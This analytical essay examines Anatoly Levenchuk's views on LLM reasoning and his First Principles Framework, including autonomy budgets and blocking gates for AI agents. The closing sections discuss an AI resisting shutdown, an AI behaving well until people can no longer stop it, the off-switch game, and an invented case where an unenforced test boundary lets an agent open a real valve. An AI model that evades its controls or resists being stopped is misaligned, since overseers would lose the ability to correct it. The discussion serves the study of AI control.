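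Levenchuk replied that he fully agreed, then added his own interpretation of the distinction. He interprets learning as acquiring an intensional definition, and inference, the later use of the network, as executing that definition. The best possible player can be approximated in stages. The best approximation was first Lee Sedol, a human champion, then the program AlphaGo, then its successor AlphaZero.

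This is the better of his two mathematical arguments. AlphaZero's developers never had a list of right moves. They supplied the rules and let the program play itself, and a win or a loss was enough to improve it. Sowa called this brute force, since the machine played far more games than a person could in a lifetime, and asked how a network would do with only as many games as a human has. That is a good question about how much practice learning takes, and Levenchuk left it unanswered, but it doesn't show that the finished player cannot reason. The weakness in Levenchuk's sequence of champions is that each beating the one before doesn't show how far the last one is from perfect play. In February 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional, with an encircling trick that another program had found.

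### Motors and aircraft

Sowa had cited lectures by Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two founders of deep learning, and a remark by their colleague Andrew Ng that neural networks automate tasks that take a person less than a second of thought. Levenchuk objected to this argument from authority, but then made one himself by pointing out that Hinton had changed his mind by May 2023.

His main answer to the claim that neural networks can't reason was that nobody uses one on its own. The claim, he wrote, is like saying that motors can't fly, which is true of a motor on a bench but not of one in an aeroplane. He pictured LLMs connected to memory, search, ordinary programs and logic engines, and called many times for a single question. He said such systems could do abduction, and he cited Toolformer, a model that had learned when to call a calculator or a search engine.

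This fits his systems thinking, since flight is a property of the aircraft that its parts lack. But he mixed this up with another meaning of "emergence". Machine-learning researchers call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger models of the same design have it, and his evidence included a Google chart of such abilities. That is like comparing two motors of different sizes rather than a motor with an aircraft. Some of the sudden jumps also come from how answers are scored. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right rises from 60% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 8% to 59%.

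He muddled the two senses further when he described GPT-4 as a system of 16 experts with 1.8 trillion parameters. Those figures came from a leak that OpenAI never confirmed. The "experts" in such a design are blocks of one network that are trained together, and they are not much like a team of specialists.

The aircraft argument also leaves room for Sowa's view. If the whole assembly reasons and one of its parts is a logic engine, he can ask which part did the reasoning. He more or less did so on 18 July, when he declared the debate settled. Levenchuk's chatbot used LangChain, a toolkit for connecting LLMs to other software, and Sowa took this as an admission that a more reliable system has to control the LLM. But LangChain's role was closer to connecting than controlling. It passed the retrieved passages to the model, and Levenchuk mentioned no step that checked the answer, though the links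 let students check it themselves.

### Six steps to a new concept

Levenchuk thought the forum was wasting its time on software verification and proposed a cycle for inventing concepts instead. He drew on the Shchedrovitsky school's methodology, TRIZ (a Soviet method for inventors) and the theory of constraints (a management method that looks for a system's bottleneck). The steps are to formalise the field with common-sense types, find the contradictions, loosen most of the types, guess at less obvious concepts, formalise again with the new concepts, and repeat from the second step until no contradictions remain.

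Consider a plant whose records mention "pump P-101".

1. The engineers formalise. P-101 is a pump, and a pump is a physical object with one serial number.
2. They find a contradiction. One file has P-101 in service since 2015, while another has it scrapped in 2021.
3. They stop insisting that P-101 is a physical object and ask what else behaves like this. A football team's goalkeeper does, because the team has had one for a century and no player has lasted that long.
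4. They guess that "P-101" names a place in the plant which different pumps fill.
5. They formalise again. One pump filled the place until 2021 and another has filled it since.
6. They check once more, and discover that the maintenance history follows the place, so the new pump has inherited its predecessor's repairs.

Ordinary database software can do the second step. Levenchuk assigned formalising and loosening to LLMs, as well as guessing, where their tendency to make things up is useful. He proposed three architectures for the cycle. One huge LLM with tools and memory could run all of it, several LLMs with different tasks could work against one another, or people and an LLM could take turns. He said the last was the usual arrangement in 2023 because models with "sparks of reasoning" had appeared only that March. His later work follows this arrangement, and he credits "LLM assistance"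 on the September 2025 version of his First Principles Framework.

The stopping rule is doubtful because a set of records can be free of contradictions and still wrong about the plant. The engineers could also have removed their contradiction by deleting one of the two files. To check the records, somebody has to go and read the serial number. Levenchuk's Popperian view of knowledge requires such tests, but the cycle he listed includes none.

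### From hunch to proof

The cycle moves back and forth along what Levenchuk calls the spectrum of formality. Loose associations, such as a mechanic's feeling that a pump sounds rough, are at one end. Probabilistic reasoning comes next, and strict logic is at the far end. He regards logic as the extreme case of Bayesian reasoning, in which every probability is 0 or 1. If A is certain, and B is certain given A, then B is certain, which is the ordinary rule of deduction. If A is 90% likely, and B is 90% likely given A, we can conclude only that B is at least 81% likely.

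Long arguments need strict reasoning because the risk of error grows with each step. If each step of a proof has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a proof of a thousand steps has about one chance in 23,000 of containing no mistake. But strict reasoning takes a lot of effort, and Levenchuk argued that people need it only for very important things and must use less formal thinking to identify them. In the thread with Sowa, he therefore asked the forum to treat texts, vector databases and LLMs as proper subjects for ontology alongside logic. Sowa answered that Prolog could already handle probability and vagueness by reasoning formally about them. That works only once somebody has written down what is vague, so it doesn't help with the mechanic who can't say why the pump sounds wrong.

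Levenchuk also put "quantum-like" reasoning on the spectrum. This kind of reasoning uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not its physics, and some psychologists use it to model people whose answers depend on the order of the questions. He believes it is common in biology and matters for decisions under uncertainty. He gave no example of a task for which an AI system had needed it, and his own chatbot did not use it.

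### The Riemann hypothesis

A much harder test of both positions came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used further computer checks to confirm both the original proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

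This contradicts Sowa's explanation of correct reasoning by LLMs, because Claude could not have looked up a proof that nobody had written in more than 160 years. Ng's limit of one second of thought no longer holds either. Claude had Lean and a mathematician to help, which might matter if Sowa was speaking of LLMs by themselves. But Lean's checker only accepts or rejects steps that somebody has to think of, and Alpöge, who guided the approach, said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

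Sowa was right about checking. No referee could have read the 17 million lines of the first version, and mathematicians would have had little reason to believe them without a strict logical system outside the network. But he had the roles backwards. He wanted the logic engine to reason and the network to support it, whereas here the network and the mathematician searched and the logic engine checked what they found.

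Levenchuk's claims held up better. A network, a checker and a person together did what he had said such combinations could do, and their work ended at the strict end of his spectrum. This success can't be credited to the approximation theorem, which would have been just as true if Claude had failed. His three architectures covered nearly every way of using an LLM, so one of them was bound to be involved.

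### General AI and its timing

In his July 2023 letters, Levenchuk gave no year for AGI. He considered human-level AI possible in principle, because a network can approximate whatever a brain computes, and named the computing budget as the main remaining problem. He expected engineers to solve it, perhaps with optical computers, and cited an estimate that optical computers' advantage over digital processors could grow to more than 100,000 times. Optical computers have had no visible part in AI development since then, and developers still train the leading models on digital chips.

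The reasoning has the same gap as his use of the theorem. If nobody knows how large a network must be to do what a person does, or whether training would produce one, nobody can say what budget is enough. His claim that capable systems would come from assembling and improving parts was stronger, because it didn't depend on a theorem.

Levenchuk apologised to the forum for his English, complained that neither Google Translate nor DeepL was much use on specialised texts, and predicted that this would change "in a couple of years". A little over two years later, his framework was out in English with an LLM among the credits, and by July 2026 he was crediting "AI-agent assistance". It is unclear from either credit how much of the English AI produced.

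## How does he want people to work with AI, and where does he see the risk?

Levenchuk wants people to set the problem and the limits, and to let AI do much of the searching within them. In the January 2026 introduction to FPF, his specification of reasoning patterns, he tells users that "you remain the principal" and that the model is the agent. The model acts on the user's behalf, as a surveyor acts for a house buyer, and the difficulty in both cases is that the agent knows more about the subject. Users therefore need the skill to ask the right questions, which Levenchuk's courses teach, and a way to check the answers, for which his tool is FPF.

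### Thinking outside the head

An exocortex is the set of external tools, notes and AI systems that a person thinks with. Its simplest part is the notebook. The First Principles Framework's *Preface (non-normative)* describes a written page as "an extension of working memory" and says that filling in a card or a table is the thinking itself rather than a record of it. An engineer can keep a few relations between pumps and valves in mind but can write down hundreds, which a colleague can then dispute.

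Unlike a notebook, an LLM can suggest relations as well as store them, so the user may end up agreeing with something that nobody has thought through. Levenchuk warns that FPF doesn't prevent this. Without good questions, he writes, users still get confident nonsense, "just more structured nonsense".

His advice on which skills keep their value follows from this. He sees little value in libraries of clever prompts and tells users to learn how to hold a rational conversation about a real problem. *Intellect stack for engineers and managers*, an Analyst Days conference abstract, applies similar thinking to careers. It warns that they will meet problems missing from their textbooks, and that neither a professional degree nor the wisdom of age will be enough.

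That is plausible, though it is also convenient for a school that teaches the remedy. But Levenchuk also believes that a machine can learn the same general disciplines as a person, so he can't argue that people need these skills because AI will never have them. A better argument is that the principal wants something done and has to answer for it. However good the AI becomes, a plant manager who can't tell a good question from a bad one is in no position to decide what he wants done or to answer for the result.

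The 2023 paper lists six courses, which Levenchuk describes as training in attention. Students first direct their attention deliberately, using an explicit list of object types, and practise until they do it automatically. Ontological Modeling teaches them to look for objects of these types. Self-Collectedness teaches them to hold that attention for a long time, including the attention of a team or a whole firm. If a plant's cooling pump keeps failing, students use Systems Thinking to pick out the systems, here a pump inside a cooling circuit inside a plant, and Methodology to look at how people work on them, such as how the repair crew aligns a shaft. Systems Engineering covers the roles and activities that a project must not lose sight of. Systems Management applies all this to the firm, which people also build.

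AI makes this training more useful in one respect, because an agent can quickly produce fifty diagnoses of the pump, and somebody has to notice if thirty of them are about the motor instead of the pump.

### What FPF contains

The First Principles Framework (FPF) is a pattern language, a collection of named, cross-referenced solutions to recurring problems. Software engineers borrowed the form from architecture. The framework's *Section E‑I* addresses it to any agent, "human or AI". Forgeplan, an outside explainer of FPF, illustrates the need for it with a meeting that three people leave with three different ideas of what they decided.

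Each pattern follows a fixed order, starting with a problem frame that describes the situation, then the problem, the forces (considerations that pull against each other), the solution and a checklist. The pattern on AI autonomy, *RoC‑Autonomy Budget & Enforcement*, is a typical example. The version on FPF Reference, an outside website that republishes Levenchuk's text, was last changed in May 2026. The situation is a robot, service or team that works without continuous human direction. The problem is that people call such things autonomous without stating any limits. One of the forces sets freedom to explore against hard safety constraints. The solution is a declared budget, and the checklist has seven requirements.

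People can use FPF on paper, as a discipline for notes and decisions, or with an AI assistant. The specification is too long for a prompt, so the user attaches it as a file for the assistant to search and asks for answers in ordinary language. Levenchuk gives the example of a team deciding whether to buy, adapt or build a set of AI agents. With FPF, the team first separates the product from the agents and from the people who will maintain them. It then lists the alternatives, says what would make one better than another, and names the test result that would justify committing money.

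The specification has changed quickly. The September 2025 edition ran to 37,534 lines, and Levenchuk labelled it both "Stable" and an "eternal alpha". By December he had dropped "Stable" and was describing FPF as a research framework that working projects already used. In January 2026 it had about 50,000 lines, and he had added a list of unreasonable expectations, among them reading it once and forming an opinion. The earlier editions open with the slogan "An Operating System for Thought", which Levenchuk replaced in June with "standards-style pattern language". The July edition has fifteen "practical-use cards", each starting from a question that a project might face, such as how to compare options or whether a figure is still current. The specification has been shifting from a theory to absorb towards a reference work that people and their AI agents consult.

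### What stronger AI leaves open

Levenchuk argues in the July edition that all this will still be necessary as AI improves. AI can produce fluent options quickly, he says, but a project still has to decide what counts as evidence, who may rely on an answer, when a claim is out of date, and "what work is actually authorized".

His point about authorisation is the strongest. Permission to shut a valve comes from whoever is responsible for the plant, and an agent doesn't acquire it by being clever. His point about evidence is weaker, because a sufficiently good AI might judge evidence better than the engineers do. But it couldn't decide by itself how much proof the plant's owner, insurer and neighbours are entitled to before they bear the risk. All of this supports having some written rules about evidence and authority, but it doesn't show that anyone needs 50,000 lines of them.

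The method is most useful in the card for actions that are expensive, dangerous or hard to reverse. The following case is invented.

A chemical plant has a bypass pipe around its cooling pump. An AI agent looking for savings proposes removing the pipe because it leaks and, according to the agent, nobody has used it for three years. Fitting a new one later would take months.

1. **Evidence.** The engineers trace the agent's claim to a flow meter, which was out of order for seven of the 36 months. The operators' log for those months shows that they used the bypass once, for six hours, while a crew replaced the pump. The claim was false, though the proposal may still be sound.
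2. **Assurance.** What matters is whether the plant can stay cool without the bypass. A safety engineer concludes that it can, provided the standby pump works and the plant runs at no more than 80% of full load. The engineer records those limits and a date for looking at them again.
3. **Constraints.** A site rule demands two independent means of cooling at all times. The main pump and the standby pump satisfy it, but passing this check doesn't authorise anybody to start cutting.
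4. **Gate decision.** The plant manager reads the results and approves the removal with the 80% limit attached. The record shows who decided and on what grounds.
5. **Readiness.** On the morning of the job, the crew finds the standby pump in pieces in the workshop. They have permission to cut the pipe, but doing so now would leave the plant with one means of cooling, so they wait.

The agent did useful work here by proposing to remove the pipe, which nobody else had thought of. Its mistake about the log was one a person might have made. Levenchuk advises teams to stop at the first result that settles the present uncertainty, so not every team needs to go through all the steps. If the log had shown monthly use, the engineers would have dropped the idea at step 1.

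FPF also scores a claim's reliability by how well the evidence supports it. When a conclusion depends on several claims, FPF forbids free-hand averaging of their scores and caps the conclusion's reliability at that of the weakest claim. Suppose the removal is safe only if the standby pump is dependable, which the engineers rate at 0.9, and the load forecast is right, which they rate at 0.8. An average would give 0.85, but FPF caps the result at 0.8. If these numbers are probabilities, the cap is a correct upper limit, but a team should expect the true figure to be lower. It would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the two claims were independent, and 0.7 if their failures never coincided.

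### Budgets for agents

The costly-action card deals with one proposal at a time. An agent that acts hundreds of times a day needs standing limits, which the autonomy pattern covers. Anyone who describes a system as autonomous must publish a budget for it, which may cap the number of actions or decisions, the risk, the resources and the period. Before each step that depends on autonomy, a gate checks what remains of the budget and whether the step is within bounds. If any check fails, the gate blocks the step. Levenchuk lists "soft gates", which warn but let the work continue, as a mistake to avoid.

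In his example, a warehouse robot may take 10,000 steps a day, at no more than 1.2 metres a second and no closer than half a metre to an obstacle, as long as its battery is at least 20% full. A ledger records each step against the budget. When the steps run out, the robot stops and calls a supervisor. The supervisor can pause it, narrow its limits or let it resume, but the robot cannot do so for itself. Similarly, an agent that has successfully tested a new route still needs an explicit decision before it adopts the route.

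The rule separating robot from supervisor requires whoever resumes the work to hold a different role assignment from whoever is using up the budget. Two copies of the same model, one working and one supervising, would satisfy the rule but have all the same blind spots. A project can prevent this by deciding who may supervise, and with AI agents it probably should.

Levenchuk wants agents to choose their own methods within set limits. FPF Reference's *The Bitter Lesson Stance* (2026) sets out this preference for goals, constraints and budgets over step-by-step scripts, except where law, safety or training calls for a script. The name comes from AI researcher Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods with more computation had repeatedly outperformed building human knowledge into AI systems.

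FPF Reference's *Bitter‑Lesson Preference (BLP)* turns this into a rule for choosing methods. When two methods are about equally safe and fit about the same budget, the team measures how much each improves with more computing power or data, and prefers the one that improves faster. In another invented case, a hand-written maintenance schedule scores 90 out of 100 on one unit of computing, 91 on two and 91 on four. A learned schedule scores 80, 87 and 93. The rule favours the learned schedule, although it does worse on the single unit the plant has now. The team may overrule this if the hand-written schedule keeps winning over a range declared in advance. It does if that range stops at two units, as it would for a plant that will never use more. A waiver needs a reason, a responsible role and an expiry date. Nobody may bypass a safety gate because a method is expected to improve with scale.

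### Does it work?

Other people have built on FPF. FPF Reference (2026) offers 284 pattern pages and a separate server where AI agents can look patterns up. agentskill.sh lists a plugin in which AI generates the options and people decide. The directory entry for codealive-ai's *fpf-problem-solving* (2026), a package that gives coding agents access to the framework, shows 39 installations since May. These suggest interest from a small audience, but none of them measures whether anyone reasons better with FPF than without it. Levenchuk says that working projects use FPF, but he gives no such comparison either.

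The text is also very heavy. Levenchuk calls the July introduction "thin", yet it contains terms such as "ProvisionalUnfoldingDemonstrationDescription@Context". He answers that the AI can read the specification and reply in plain words. Users then don't have to learn the vocabulary, but those who have never seen the pattern can't tell whether the AI applied it or just wrote something that sounds careful. He accepts that FPF is "probably too heavy" for small tasks where feedback is quick and easy to get and nobody will reuse or audit the decision.

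Sutton's essay also poses a problem for FPF. A long specification of how to think, written largely by one man and loaded into an AI system, looks much like the built-in human knowledge that Sutton thought a waste of time. Levenchuk could reply that FPF mostly sets constraints and leaves the search to the machine. But FPF also includes a canonical cycle of reasoning and detailed forms for recording it, and the line between a constraint and a method is not always clear.

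His own rule for comparing methods would settle the matter. A tester could give several generations of a model the same projects, with and without the First Principles Framework (FPF), and have engineers grade the results without knowing which projects used it. If FPF's advantage shrinks as the models improve, stronger AI won't need it. The projects would have to run for months, because a short test could miss the benefit. According to FPF's preface, a first answer may be no better with the framework than without it, and its value lies in keeping answers coherent as people revise them.

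### A boundary on paper

In his dated statements on AI risk in the First Principles Framework (FPF), Levenchuk writes as an engineer responsible for a particular system. The autonomy pattern of May 2026 draws on research into keeping AI systems interruptible, and on risk frameworks from the US standards agency NIST and the international body ISO. Regulation appears as a constraint that a project has to obey. The pattern's "pause" stops one agent in one project, not the development of AI in general. Ethics has its own part of the specification, Part D, but FPF's *Preface Catalog* lists no headings under it, so it seems much less developed than the rules for evidence and work.

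His warning against using one sentence for four purposes helps to explain how a written limit can fail. "The agent works only inside the test network" may define the test, describe a gate that blocks outside traffic, make somebody responsible for keeping the network closed, or report that no traffic got out. People who read it quickly tend to assume it does all four.

Suppose an engineering firm tests an AI agent on a copy of a plant's control system, and the test plan contains that sentence. The engineers take it as a report that the network is closed, although the sentence only defines the test. But a technician has left a cable connecting the copy to the real plant. When the agent tries opening a valve, a valve in the real plant opens.

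So a written boundary existed, but nothing enforced it. Levenchuk is right to insist on gates that block, but his requirement is also only text until someone tries to get through the gate and fails. His ledger might not have helped either, because it records the work that the gate admits and would miss traffic that leaves by a route nobody knows about.

### Could anyone correct a superintelligence?

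Levenchuk sees an AI model as one part of a larger system of people, firms and tools, and safety as a property of the whole system. In the valve example, neither the forgotten cable nor the agent's failure to check where it was could have caused the result alone. People can therefore make AI safer without perfecting the model, by changing who checks it, what it can reach and who bears the losses when it goes wrong. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher, also approaches AI alignment through active inference, the theory of agents on which Levenchuk relies. Separately from Levenchuk, he helped found the Gaia Consortium, which aims to build a decentralised system for understanding the world and making decisions on the scale of a civilisation.

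Some researchers think this approach would fail against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a new goal, since either would leave its current one unachieved. An AI with the wrong goal could therefore behave well while people were able to stop it, then turn on them once they no longer could. Levenchuk's engineers improve a design by seeing what fails and changing the next version, but on Bostrom's account the first serious failure might leave nobody able to do that.

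The research that the autonomy pattern cites shows how hard this is to get round. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Let U be the value of some action to the person. If the robot acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average over the possibilities. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits and lets the person decide, it can expect

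E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth −2 on average, and waiting is worth 6, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone.

The robot loses this reason to wait when it is certain of the action's value. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, waiting gains it nothing, and if the person presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9. A misaligned AI is worse, because it doesn't value U. The autonomy pattern requires that a supervisor be able to stop the agent, but gives the agent no reason to accept being stopped.

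Another of Levenchuk's rules has a similar limit. In FPF, every change must have an external agent behind it, and "It configured itself" counts as an error in the description. The rule is useful in a plant, where people then have to find out who altered the settings. But an AI that rewrites its own code can also satisfy the rule if someone describes one part of it as changing another, and that description doesn't make the AI any easier to stop.

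The larger system offers some protection. Even a very capable AI would at first depend on electricity, computers and human cooperation, and other AI systems could watch it. Bostrom's argument also assumes an AI that pursues a goal consistently over a long time, and nobody has to build one. But people can be deceived and computers broken into, and supervising AIs may share the flaws of the one they supervise. Levenchuk's theory of evolution already includes this danger, in the form of a cell that thrives but kills the animal it belongs to. His gates and budgets suit agents that are careless, mistaken or overconfident. They would help against an AI able to alter the gates only if people had used them earlier to decide not to build it or not to connect it.
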